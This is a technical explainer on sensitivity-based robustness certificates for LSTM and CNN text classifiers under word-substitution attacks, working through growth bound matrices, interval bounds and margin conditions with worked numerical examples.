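# Sensitivity-based certificates for recurrent and convolutional text classifiers

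## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier has to prove

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of ten topics for an online question. A robustness certificate proves that a trained classifier's prediction for a given input stays the same for every input in a stated set. Here, the set contains the texts made by replacing words in the original with near-synonyms. A sensitivity-based certificate bounds how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes, then shows that the largest change this bound allows across the set is too small to change the label.

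Replacing a single word can change an ordinary classifier's prediction. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a review in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that contains the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". Their normally trained model labelled the review negative, but replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the label to positive. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, and they call a procedure that searches for one an attack.

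*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences into three main families: training on altered inputs, detecting or restraining the alterations, and certification. A classifier from either of the first two families may resist every attack tried so far and still fail on an untested substitution. A certificate is meant to rule out such failures.

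Two papers from Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco build sensitivity bounds for this purpose. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) bounds the network's first derivatives with an array called a growth bound matrix. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds bounds on the second derivatives. Both papers treat recurrent and convolutional networks, which are far smaller than today's large language models and have equations short enough to differentiate by hand.

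### From words to scores

A network computes with numbers, so the first step is to convert each word to a vector using a word embedding, a table that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways. Both growth-bound papers use GloVe, a ready-made table with 300 numbers per word. A sentence of $N$ words becomes $N$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, or $300N$ numbers in all. Bouri and Saoud freeze the table, so distances between words stay the same while the rest of the network trains.

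The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the words in order. It carries two vectors along: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is its output at word $t$. Four gates control the update:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(\Theta^{(f)}v_t + U^{(f)}h_{t-1} + b^{(f)}) \\
I_t &= \sigma(\Theta^{(I)}v_t + U^{(I)}h_{t-1} + b^{(I)}) \\
g_t &= \tanh(\Theta^{(g)}v_t + U^{(g)}h_{t-1} + b^{(g)}) \\
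o_t &= \sigma(\Theta^{(o)}v_t + U^{(o)}h_{t-1} + b^{(o)})
\end{aligned}
$$

$$
c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + I_t\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)
$$

The matrices $\Theta$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory is kept, the cell gate $g_t$ supplies new content, the input gate $I_t$ sets how much of that content enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory is passed to $h_t$. The LSTM compresses a sentence of any length into its last hidden state $h_N$. The papers test a bidirectional version (BiLSTM), in which a second LSTM runs from the end of the sentence to the start. Since every cell feeds the next one, a change to the first word passes through all the cells in between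 before it reaches $h_N$, and a bound has to track the change through each of them.

The text CNN, a convolutional neural network, has no memory. It slides a window of $k$ words along the sentence, applies the same weights at every position $t$, and keeps the largest result:

$$
u_t = \phi\Big(b + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} W_l\,v_{t+l}\Big), \qquad z = \max_{1\le t\le N-k+1} u_t
$$

The first operation is the convolution and the second is max-pooling, which works separately on each entry of $u_t$. Each entry belongs to one filter, and its pooled value measures how strongly that filter's word pattern occurs anywhere in the sentence. Both papers use windows of 3, 4 and 5 words. The 2025 paper uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, as the activation function $\phi$. The 2026 paper uses tanh because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

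Both networks produce a feature vector $z$, which for the LSTM is the last hidden state. A final layer computes a score $s_c$ for each class $c$ from these features, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In the simplest case, the final layer is linear and $s_c = a_c\cdot z + b_c$.

### The substitution set and the box around it

For each word $w_i$, both growth-bound papers collect a set $S(w_i)$ of up to 8 nearest neighbours, all within Euclidean distance 0.5 in GloVe space. Let $C_i$ stand for the choices at position $i$: the original word together with its neighbours. The substitution set of a sentence $x$ contains every sentence that takes one word from each $C_i$ in turn, which in symbols is a product of sets:

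$$
S_{adv}(x) = C_1\times C_2\times\cdots\times C_N .
$$

Any number of words may change at once, but the sentence's length and word order stay fixed, so the set excludes insertions and deletions. Whether replacing a word with a neighbour in GloVe space preserves the sentence's meaning is a separate problem.

Running a classifier on every sentence in the set would verify it, but the sets are too large. With 8 substitutes and the original word, each position offers 9 choices, and 20 such positions give $9^{20}$, about $1.2\times10^{19}$ sentences. Checking them at a million sentences a second would take some 385,000 years. Real sets have fewer choices at some positions because many words have no close neighbour, including 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues. Even so, the sets remain too large to check. For IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, Jia and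 colleagues count a median of $10^{31}$ variants per review and a maximum of $10^{271}$. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, give an average of $6^{108}$, roughly $10^{84}$.

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would stop any substitution from changing the output, but it fails because neighbourhoods chain together, so words with opposite meanings would share a vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words would collapse into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

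What verifiers do instead is enclose the finite set in a continuous region. The embedding box is the smallest coordinate-wise interval region that contains the vectors of a word and its allowed substitutes. Writing $\varphi(w)_j$ for coordinate $j$ of the vector of $w$, its sides are

$$
\ell_{ij} = \min_{w\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}}\varphi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w\in S(w_i)\cup\{w_i\}}\varphi(w)_j .
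$$

Two numbers per coordinate replace the list of words, and the description of a sentence grows linearly with its length rather than exponentially.

The box also includes regions that contain no words. Suppose that vectors had two coordinates, with a word at (0, 0) and substitutes at (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3). The box then has a corner at (0.4, 0.3), where no word lies. Dong and colleagues point out that this extra volume can grow exponentially with the dimension of the word vectors. They prefer the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the substitutes, which in the example is the triangle with the three words at its corners. They also consider a ball of fixed radius, which ignores where the substitutes lie and can miss some of them. Verification methods still use the box because they pass bounds through a network coordinate by coordinate, and a box already has that form.

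How far can a substitution within distance 0.5 move the input? The answer depends on how one measures. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squares of the coordinate changes $\delta_j$, whereas a bound built from derivatives adds up the absolute changes themselves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$
\sum_{j=1}^{300}|\delta_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{300}\,\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{300}\delta_j^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; 17.32\times0.5 \;=\; 8.66 .
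$$

The extreme case occurs when all 300 coordinates shift by about 0.029 each. A step with a small Euclidean length can therefore be seventeen times larger when measured by the sum that enters the bound.

The far corner of the box can be much farther from the original word than any substitute is. If the 8 substitutes each displace a different eighth of the coordinates, the corner combines all their displacements and lies at a summed distance of about 24.5 from the original word. A derivative bound can avoid using that distance. Its derivative limits must hold throughout the box, but it can multiply them by the displacements of the actual substitutes.

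All of this arithmetic assumes that neighbours are chosen in the same vector space as the network's input. The growth-bound papers describe their setting that way and cite Jia and colleagues for it. However, Jia and colleagues chose neighbours using "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart, and gave the classifier GloVe vectors. A distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted space puts no limit on the distance in the GloVe space, so anyone who uses both has to measure the displacements again in the GloVe space.

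### The condition on the margins

Let $y$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$. The margin over a rival class $r$ is the difference between their scores, $m_r(x') = s_y(x') - s_r(x')$. A certificate for $x$ has to establish that

$$
m_r(x') > 0 \quad\text{for every rival } r\ne y \text{ and every } x'\in S_{adv}(x).
$$

The verifier has to prove that the inequality holds for every sentence and every rival class (nine of them in a task with ten topics), because an attacker needs only one sentence and one rival for which it fails.

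In practice the verifier proves the inequality over the boxes. The boxes contain every allowed sentence, so a proof over them also holds for the substitution set. But the proof can fail even when no substitution changes the prediction. Take the two-coordinate word from above and let the margin be $1 - 2x_1 - 2x_2$. The margin is 1, 0.2 and 0.4 at the three real words, so no substitution changes the prediction. At the empty corner it is $-0.4$, so the proof over the box fails. A failed certificate therefore means only that this method was inconclusive, and is not evidence that the classifier is fragile.

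The condition does not require the prediction to be correct. A classifier that labels every review positive has a valid certificate for each review, including the negative ones. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified inputs that the classifier also labels correctly.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

A bound is sound if it is never smaller than the true worst case, and a sound bound is tight if it is close to that worst case. If the margin is 0.5 and substitutions can lower it by at most 0.30, a bound of 0.32 is sound and tight, and it certifies the input. A bound of 3.0 is also sound, but it exceeds the margin and so cannot certify the input. A bound of 0.28 would certify the input, but it is unsound because substitutions can lower the margin by more than that.

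Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certificate. Accuracy under attack is the share of tested inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack, and it proves nothing about other attacks. If a classifier labels 880 of 1,000 reviews correctly and 600 of those have certificates, certified accuracy is 60%. If an attack succeeds on 130 of the 880, accuracy under attack is 75%. The share of reviews on which the classifier is right for every allowed sentence is between 60% and 75%. It is uncertain because 150 reviews withstood the attack but have no certificate.

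The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow or wide. A CNN that Jia and colleagues trained for certification had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy under attack of 75.0%. For a CNN trained on randomly altered copies of the data, the figures were 0.3% and 35.2%.

For the comparison to be fair, the attack has to use the same substitution set as the certificate, and some common attacks take their synonyms from other sources, such as the lexical database WordNet. The percentages also have to be calculated over the same set of inputs. Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which would turn the 75% above into 750 out of 880, or 85%. Both growth-bound papers also use the phrase "certified robust accuracy" for figures that come from attacks.

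A global bound holds over the whole input domain, while a local bound holds only in a region around one input. For example, tanh has a global slope bound of 1. Between 2.9 and 3.1 its slope stays below 0.013, so a step of 0.1 inside that interval changes the output by at most 0.0013, whereas the global bound would allow a change of 0.1. Local bounds can be much tighter, but the verifier has to recompute them for each input.

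The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so it is defined only once we choose the norms that measure those changes. For example, a function that adds up 300 coordinates has a derivative of 1 with respect to each coordinate. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if we measure the input change by summing absolute values, but 17.32 if we use Euclidean distance.

Bouri and Saoud state in an appendix that the largest entry of their matrix is a Lipschitz constant. This holds when the input norm is the sum of absolute values and the output norm is the largest single change. Multiplying that entry by the Euclidean radius of 0.5 would wrongly limit the change in the sum to 0.5, when the sum can change by 8.66.

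### The steps of the task

A sensitivity-based verifier proceeds in this order (the numbers are invented for illustration):

1. Fix the substitution set and build the boxes. Let the sentence have 20 words, each with substitutes that shift its coordinates by at most 8.66 in sum.
2. Bound the change in the features. If no derivative of any feature exceeds 0.002 in size anywhere in the boxes, no feature can move by more than $20\times8.66\times0.002\approx0.35$.
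3. Carry that bound to the margin. The final layer weights the features, and for a given rival the relevant weights are the entries of $a_y-a_r$. If their absolute values add up to 3, the margin can fall by at most 1.04.
4. Compare this with the margin on the original sentence, for every rival. A smallest margin of 1.2 earns a certificate. A smallest margin of 0.9 leaves the matter open, and a tighter bound at step 2 or 3 might still settle it.
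5. Report certified accuracy over all test inputs, including those that the classifier got wrong, and give any accuracy under attack separately, for the same inputs and the same substitution set.

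## Bounding the first derivatives of a convolutional text model

For a text CNN, the filter weights limit the derivatives of the features almost directly. An LSTM takes more work.

### The growth bound matrix

Bouri and Saoud treat the network up to its features as a function $F$, which takes a vector $x$ of $n_x$ numbers from a domain $X$ and returns $n_y$ numbers. For the CNN, $x$ holds all the word vectors of the sentence, placed end to end, and the outputs are the pooled features $z_i$. A matrix $M$ with $n_y$ rows and $n_x$ columns is a growth bound matrix (GBM) for $F$ on $X$ if

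$$
\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij}\quad\text{for every } x\in X \text{ and all } i, j .
$$

Entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper bound on how fast output $i$ can change when only input coordinate $j$ changes. A function has many growth bound matrices, because raising any entry of one gives another. Smaller entries give tighter certificates.

Bouri and Saoud cut film reviews off at 512 words, which gives 153,600 input coordinates. If the 128 filters in their settings are for each of the three window widths, there are 384 features and the matrix has about 59 million entries. Most of those entries repeat because a CNN applies the same weights at every position.

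Now suppose that a substitution moves the input from $x$ to $x'=x+\delta$. The matrix limits the effect on each output:

$$
|F_i(x')-F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{n_x} M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .
$$

The proof uses the mean value theorem: when a differentiable function of one variable changes over an interval, the change equals the interval's length times the slope at some point inside it. To get down to one variable, follow the straight line from $x$ to $x'$ by setting $g(s)=F_i(x+s\delta)$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. For some $s^*$ on the way,

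$$
F_i(x')-F_i(x) = g'(s^*) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_x}\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(c)\,\delta_j, \qquad c = x+s^*\delta .
$$

Taking absolute values and replacing each derivative by its bound $M_{ij}$ gives the inequality. The point $c$ is unknown and may differ between outputs, but the inequality still holds because the entries of $M$ bound the derivatives at every point of $X$.

The point $c$ must lie in $X$, so the domain has to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Bouri and Saoud leave this condition out of their statement and take $c$ from $X$ in the proof. Without convexity, the bound can fail. For example, if $X$ consists of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, $F$ can be 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, with a smooth rise between them. The derivative is then zero everywhere on $X$, so $M=0$ satisfies the definition,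 yet $F$ changes by 1 between $x=0.5$ and $x=2.5$.

A substitution set has the same defect, because its sentences are isolated points in the space of word vectors. Even computing the gradient at every allowed sentence would not give a certificate, since the function might be flat at all of those points and steep in between. The embedding boxes are convex, so bounds on the gradient that hold throughout them are enough.

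### Where the idea comes from

Growth bounds come from control theory, where engineers want to know which states a machine can reach from a starting state known only roughly. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) defines a growth bound as a function from the distance between two starting states to a limit on their distance after a fixed time. The distance and the limit each have a separate value for each coordinate. The paper constructs such a function from a matrix $L$ whose entries limit the partial derivatives of the system's equations over a region, which the paper requires to be convex. Without outside disturbances, two states that start at most $r$ apart are at most $e^{L\tau}r$ apart after time $\tau$.

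The diagonal entries of $L$ keep their sign because a coordinate that tends to return to equilibrium reduces differences over time. A CNN maps its input to its output in a single step, so its growth bound matrix uses absolute values for every entry.

*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019), a software library for this kind of analysis, turns the growth bound into a box. It simulates the system from the centre of the starting box, then adds and subtracts the growth bound for the box's half-width. In their LSTM derivation, Bouri and Saoud adapt a result from a later book by Meyer, Devonport and Arcak.

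A loose bound can make the method fail entirely. In one example from the 2015 control paper, a controller has to steer a vehicle around a maze. The algorithm found a controller when the matrix $L$ was computed separately for each steering command. With a single matrix for all commands, the bound was still sound, but the planning problem built on it had no solution.

Taking absolute values of the derivatives is one source of looseness. Meyer, Coogan and Arcak (2018), in *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity*, show that if every derivative keeps one sign over the box, evaluating the function at two opposite corners for each output gives the smallest box that contains all the outputs. A growth bound matrix discards the signs. For example, $\tanh(x)$ always rises, so for $x$ between 0 and 2 its values at the end points give the exact range, 0 to 0.964. The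 growth bound starts from the value at the midpoint, $\tanh(1)=0.762$, and allows a change of 1 in each direction, because $x$ is at most 1 from the midpoint and the steepest slope is 1. This gives a range of $-0.238$ to 1.762, which is more than twice as wide and includes values above 1 that tanh never takes.

### Reading the matrix off the filters

Filter $i$ of width $k$ gives weight $(W_l)_{iq}$ to coordinate $q$ of the word at place $l$ in the window, where $0 \le l \le k-1$. Coordinate $q$ of word $p$ affects only the windows that contain word $p$. In the window starting at word $t$, word $p$ is at place $p-t$, so the coordinate has weight $(W_{p-t})_{iq}$. The slopes of ReLU and tanh are between 0 and 1, so the derivative of that window's output with respect to that coordinate is at most $|(W_{p-t})_{iq}|$ in absolute value.

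Max-pooling then keeps the window with the largest output, and the derivative of the pooled feature is the derivative of that one window. Since the winning window can differ from input to input, the matrix has to allow for any of them:

$$
M_{i,(p,q)} = \max_{l}\,|(W_l)_{iq}| ,
$$

where $l$ runs over the places that word $p$ can occupy. A word in the middle of the sentence can occupy all $k$ places, the first word only place 0 and the last word only place $k-1$. Nothing in the formula depends on what the words are. The bound is global, so the verifier computes it once per trained model.

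Bouri and Saoud's printed formula differs from this one, probably because of a slip in notation: its index shifts along the flattened input by one coordinate at a time, where it should shift by one whole word. Read literally, the formula also takes the maximum over weights that belong to other coordinates, and from the end of the first window onwards every entry in a row equals the filter's largest weight. The resulting bound is still sound but looser.

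The mean value theorem also does not apply directly, because ReLU has a kink at zero and max-pooling has one wherever two windows tie. The bound still holds, since an argument that uses no derivatives proves it and also gives a tighter one.

### Four words and one filter

Suppose a sentence has four words with two coordinates each: (0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2). A single filter of width 2 has weights (0.5, −0.2) for the first word in the window and (0.1, 0.4) for the second. The filter has no bias and uses ReLU activation. The three windows give 0.26, 0.48 and 0.19, so the pooled feature is 0.48.

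Suppose that substitutions can move every coordinate by 0.1 in either direction. The matrix gives these limits:

| Word | Places it can occupy | Entries of $M$ | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 2 | first or second | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 3 | first or second | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 4 | second | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.30. (The printed formula, taken literally, has 0.5 in all eight entries and gives 0.40.)

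But the feature cannot change by as much as 0.30, because its value always comes from a single two-word window and that sum includes changes to all four words. The output of one window can change by at most $0.1\times(0.5+0.2+0.1+0.4)=0.12$.

To turn this into a proof, let $a_t$ be the outputs of the windows before the substitution and $b_t$ the outputs after it, and let $D$ be the largest of the differences $|a_t-b_t|$. Whichever window wins afterwards, its new output is at most $D$ above its old one, and its old output was at most $\max_t a_t$. So the maximum rises by at most $D$. Swapping the roles of $a$ and $b$ shows that it falls by at most $D$. ReLU and tanh never enlarge a difference, so each window's change is at most the weighted sum of the changes to its own words, and

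$$
|z_i(x')-z_i(x)| \;\le\; B_i \;=\; \max_t \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\sum_q |(W_l)_{iq}|\,|\delta_{t+l,q}| .
$$

The bound $B_i$ is never larger than the one from $M$, because each window's sum covers only some of the words and every weight in it is at most the matching entry of $M$. It requires neither a convex domain nor a differentiable function. In the example it is also exact, because moving the second word to (0.5, 0.4) and the third to (0.3, 0.4) lowers the middle window's value to 0.36, which is still the largest.

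The repair tightens the bound more on longer texts. If all the weights have the same size and every coordinate moves equally, the matrix bound sums over $N$ words and the window bound over $k$, so the matrix bound is looser by a factor of $N/k$. That factor is 40 for a 200-word review and a filter of width 5, and about 171 for 512 words and width 3. Unequal weights increase it, because $M$ takes the larger weight for each coordinate. With the small filter above, the factor is $0.75N-0.5$, or 2.5 for four words and 383.5 for 512. If only one word may change, the two bounds are close, at 0.09 and 0.07 for the second word alone.

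The window-wise bound also takes little computation. For a fixed $\delta$, it requires one more run of the convolution and pooling, with absolute values in place of the weights and the inputs. To cover a whole substitution set, the verifier finds the substitute with the largest weighted displacement for each word and each place in the window. It then adds these displacements within each window and keeps the largest total. For 20 words with 8 substitutes each and a filter of width 5, this covers about $10^{19}$ sentences with at most 800 weighted sums per filter.

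This repair cannot be expressed as a growth bound matrix, because $B_i$ is the largest of several weighted sums and each row of $M$ can represent only one.

### From the features to the margin

Bouri and Saoud's inequality stops at the pooled features. They write that a small $M$ certifies that the original and the altered input stay in the same class, but the class depends on the final layer too. With a linear final layer, $s_c=a_c\cdot z+b_c$, the margin over a rival $r$ is

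$$
m_r(x) = \sum_i (a_{y,i}-a_{r,i})\,z_i(x) + b_y-b_r .
$$

The biases cancel when one subtracts the margin on the original sentence from the margin on the altered one, so

$$
|m_r(x')-m_r(x)| \;\le\; \sum_i |a_{y,i}-a_{r,i}|\,B_i .
$$

The classifier has a certificate for $x$ if $m_r(x)$ exceeds the right-hand side for every rival $r$. $B_i$ can be any sound bound on the change in feature $i$, including the one from $M$.

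Subtracting the two classes' weights before taking absolute values gives a tighter bound on the margin. If a feature's weight is 0.9 for the predicted class and 0.8 for the rival, changing the feature by 1 changes the margin by only 0.1. Bounding the two scores separately would give a bound of 1.7.

Suppose the four-word example has two classes, a weight difference of 2 for the single feature, and a bias difference of −0.46. The margin is $2\times0.48-0.46=0.50$. The growth bound matrix allows the margin to fall by up to $2\times0.30=0.60$, so the certificate fails. For the same network and substitutions, the window-wise bound allows a fall of up to $2\times0.12=0.24$, which leaves a margin of at least 0.26, so the certificate succeeds.

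The final layer is also why a small $M$ does not by itself show that a classifier is robust. Dividing all of a ReLU network's filter weights and filter biases by ten and multiplying the final layer's weights by ten makes every feature and every entry of $M$ ten times smaller. The scores do not change, so the classifier is just as easy to fool as before. Bouri and Saoud penalise the sum of the entries of $M$ during training, and a network could lower that sum partly by shifting weight into the final layer. They also apply weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which discourages this shift but does not rule it out. The rescaling does not affect the margin inequality, because the two factors of ten cancel.

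Even with exact limits on the individual features, the margin bound can be loose, because it is computed as if all the features reached their worst values on the same sentence. If two identical filters have weight differences of $+1$ and $-1$, their effects on the margin always cancel, but the bound adds their magnitudes. Linear relaxation, which keeps track of signs, can remove some of this looseness.

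### What the matrix says about Lipschitz constants

The largest entry of $M$ is a Lipschitz constant if we measure input changes in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute coordinate changes) and output changes in the maximum norm (the largest absolute coordinate change). If we use the maximum norm for both, the largest row sum of $M$ is a Lipschitz constant.

Bouri and Saoud's appendix proof uses the maximum norm for the output but doesn't specify a norm for the input. The statement is false if the input norm is also the maximum norm. For $F(x)=x_1+x_2$, both entries of $M$ are 1. Raising both coordinates by 1 changes the input by 1 in the maximum norm but changes the output by 2. The row sum of $M$, also 2, gives the correct bound.

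For the four-word example, where every coordinate moves by 0.1, the options compare as follows:

| Input norm | Constant from $M$ | Size of the input change | Limit on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | largest entry, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean | root of the row's summed squares, 1.13 | 0.283 | 0.32 |
| Maximum | row sum, 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

Combining the largest entry with the maximum norm would give $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, which is unsound because the feature can really move by 0.12.

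The matrix is more informative than a single constant because it treats each direction separately, as Bouri and Saoud argue. If only the first coordinate of the fourth word moves by 0.1, the matrix bounds the change by 0.01, while the constants in the table give bounds of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.30.

The bound from $M$ can still be much larger than the best possible Lipschitz constant. For the pooled feature, the true constant in the maximum norm is 1.2 at any sentence length, which is the sum of the absolute weights in one window. The row sum of $M$ is 3.0 for four words and 460.2 for 512, because each entry of $M$ is the worst case for one derivative, and these worst cases occur at different inputs.

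## Carrying first-derivative bounds through an LSTM

Bouri and Saoud bound the derivatives of a single LSTM cell. Because a change to an early word passes through every later cell, a certificate for a whole sentence also needs a rule for combining these bounds across cells.

### The derivatives of one cell

An LSTM cell takes the current word vector $v_t$, the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the previous cell state $c_{t-1}$, and it returns $h_t$ and $c_t$. Let $T_f$, $T_I$, $T_g$ and $T_o$ be the pre-activations of the four gates, meaning the weighted sums before the sigmoid or tanh acts on them. For unit $i$ of the cell state and coordinate $j$ of the word, the product and chain rules give

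$$
\frac{\partial c_t^i}{\partial v_t^j} = \Theta^{(f)}_{ij}\,\sigma'(T_f^i)\,c_{t-1}^i + \Theta^{(I)}_{ij}\,\sigma'(T_I^i)\tanh(T_g^i) + \Theta^{(g)}_{ij}\,\sigma(T_I^i)\tanh'(T_g^i).
$$

The word can change how much old memory the cell keeps, how much new content it lets in, and what that content is, and each of these effects has its own term. The hidden state adds the output gate:

$$
\frac{\partial h_t^i}{\partial v_t^j} = \Theta^{(o)}_{ij}\,\sigma'(T_o^i)\tanh(c_t^i) + \sigma(T_o^i)\tanh'(c_t^i)\,\frac{\partial c_t^i}{\partial v_t^j}.
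$$

The derivatives with respect to $h_{t-1}$ have the same form, with the recurrent weights $U$ in place of $\Theta$. For the previous cell state the formulas are shorter:

$$
\frac{\partial c_t^i}{\partial c_{t-1}^i} = \sigma(T_f^i), \qquad \frac{\partial h_t^i}{\partial c_{t-1}^i} = \sigma(T_o^i)\,\sigma(T_f^i)\tanh'(c_t^i).
$$

A unit's old cell state affects only that unit, so the derivatives between different units are zero. Bouri and Saoud's printed formula leaves out this restriction and fills the whole block with positive entries. The bound is still sound, but with their 64 hidden units, each row sum in the block is 64 times larger than necessary.

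With 300 coordinates per word, the growth bound matrix of one cell has 64 rows and $300+64+64=428$ columns.

### From ranges to a matrix entry

These derivatives depend on the input, unlike the weights of a CNN filter, so the matrix requires their largest magnitudes over a whole domain. The procedure in the appendix of Bouri and Saoud's paper starts from three boxes: $V$ for the word vector, $H$ for the previous hidden state and $C$ for the previous cell state. The paper calls them "input intervals" but gives no values. For a certificate, $V$ must contain the word and its substitutes, and $H$ and $C$ must contain every state that the preceding words can produce.

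The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Find the range of each pre-activation. For the upper end, use the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the lower end.
2. Find the ranges of the gates. The sigmoid and tanh always rise, so their values at the two ends are enough.
3. Find the ranges of $\sigma'$ and $\tanh'$. Both slopes are largest at zero and fall away on either side, so the minimum is at an end of the interval. The maximum is at zero if the interval contains zero, and otherwise at the end nearer to zero.
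4. Find the range of the new cell state $c_t$.
5. Combine these ranges in the derivative formulas. The matrix entry is the larger of the two end points in absolute value.

Consider an LSTM cell with one unit whose input word is a single number $v$. Let the pre-activations be $T_f=v-h_{t-1}$, $T_I=v+h_{t-1}$, $T_g=2v+h_{t-1}$ and $T_o=v+h_{t-1}+0.5$. Suppose $v$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, $h_{t-1}$ between 0 and 0.2, and $c_{t-1}$ between 0.5 and 0.7.

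| Gate | Pre-activation | Gate value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.426 to 0.574 | 0.244 to 0.250 |
| Input | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.475 to 0.622 | 0.235 to 0.250 |
| Cell | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.197 to 0.664 | 0.559 to 1 |
| Output | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.599 to 0.731 | 0.197 to 0.240 |

The new cell state then lies between 0.09 and 0.82. Its derivative with respect to the word lies between 0.60 and 1.59, and that of the hidden state lies between 0.22 and 1.31. The matrix entry is therefore 1.31, although the hidden state's derivative never exceeds about 0.81 on this domain. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the factors as independent, when $v$ and $h$ enter all four gates and the inputs that maximise one factor do not maximise the others.

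Step 4 of the printed algorithm is circular. It bounds $c_t$ by evaluating the cell at the midpoint of the boxes and adding a derivative bound times the width of each box, but the algorithm for that derivative bound requires the range of $c_t$. The circularity can be removed because the derivative of $c_t$ contains $c_{t-1}$, not $c_t$, and the box $C$ already supplies the range of $c_{t-1}$. The derivative-bound algorithm also lists the sigmoid's slope for the cell gate where the formula has the slope of tanh. At zero the tanh slope is four times as large, so an implementation that followed the printed line could produce an unsound bound.

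Multiplying the gate ranges directly, as the example does, avoids derivatives at this step and gives a narrower range than the midpoint formula. For the same cell, the midpoint formula gives 0.02 to 0.90 with half the width of each box, which is enough for soundness, and −0.42 to 1.34 with the full width, as printed in the paper.

### How large the cell state can grow

The hidden state always lies between −1 and 1 because it is a sigmoid times a tanh. The cell state has no fixed limit, because at each step it keeps a fraction of its old value and adds a number between −1 and 1. Starting from zero, it can approach a magnitude of 512 after 512 words.

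The size of the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ matters because it is a factor in the derivative of the new cell state. The slope of the forget gate can reach 0.25, so an old state of 512 can make that derivative as large as 128 times the word's forget-gate weight.

A limit on the forget gate gives a limit on the cell state. If the gate never exceeds $\bar f<1$, then

$$
|c_t| \;\le\; 1+\bar f\,|c_{t-1}| \;\le\; 1+\bar f+\bar f^2+\dots \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\bar f}.
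$$

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) proves this for any LSTM with bounded weights and inputs. The infinite sum is 10 for $\bar f=0.9$ and 1,000 for $\bar f=0.999$. When $\bar f$ is close to 1, it is better to stop the sum at the actual sentence length. For $\bar f=0.999$ and 512 words, the sum is then about 401.

Interval arithmetic overstates how much a large cell state $c_{t-1}$ can increase the derivative of the hidden state. In that derivative, the term containing $c_{t-1}$ is multiplied by $\tanh'(c_t)$, which is tiny when $c_t$ is large. Since $\sigma'(T_f)=f_t(1-f_t)$, the size of the whole term is at most $|\Theta^{(f)}_{ij}|$ times $|u\tanh'(u+s)|$, where $u=f_tc_{t-1}$ and $s$ is the new content, between −1 and 1. The second factor never exceeds about 1.2, however large $c_{t-1}$ is. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound when the range of $c_t$ includes zero,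 because it combines the largest $c_{t-1}$ with the steepest slope of tanh. A bound on the cell state is still necessary because the next cell receives $c_t$ directly.

### Why one cell does not certify a sentence

Bouri and Saoud compute the LSTM matrix only for the last cell in each direction, on the ground that the classifier uses the final hidden state. Bouri and colleagues do the same for their second-derivative tensor. In the last forward cell, the only word among the inputs is the last word of the sentence. All the earlier words enter through $h_{N-1}$ and $c_{N-1}$, so the change in $h_N$ satisfies

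$$
|\Delta h_N| \;\le\; M_v|\Delta v_N| + M_h|\Delta h_{N-1}| + M_c|\Delta c_{N-1}| ,
$$

where $M_v$, $M_h$ and $M_c$ are the blocks of the matrix and the absolute values apply entry by entry. Neither paper bounds the last two changes. One could insert the trivial limits, 2 for each hidden coordinate and $2/(1-\bar f)$ for each cell coordinate. But no entry of $h_N$ can change by more than 2 in any case, and the resulting bound will often be larger than that.

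In a bidirectional LSTM, the two last-cell matrices do not bound the full effect of changing even a single word. If only the last word changes, the forward matrix bounds the effect on the forward state, since the earlier states stay the same. But the backward LSTM reads that word first and carries the change through every other cell to its final state. In any sentence longer than one word, no word is at the last cell in both directions.

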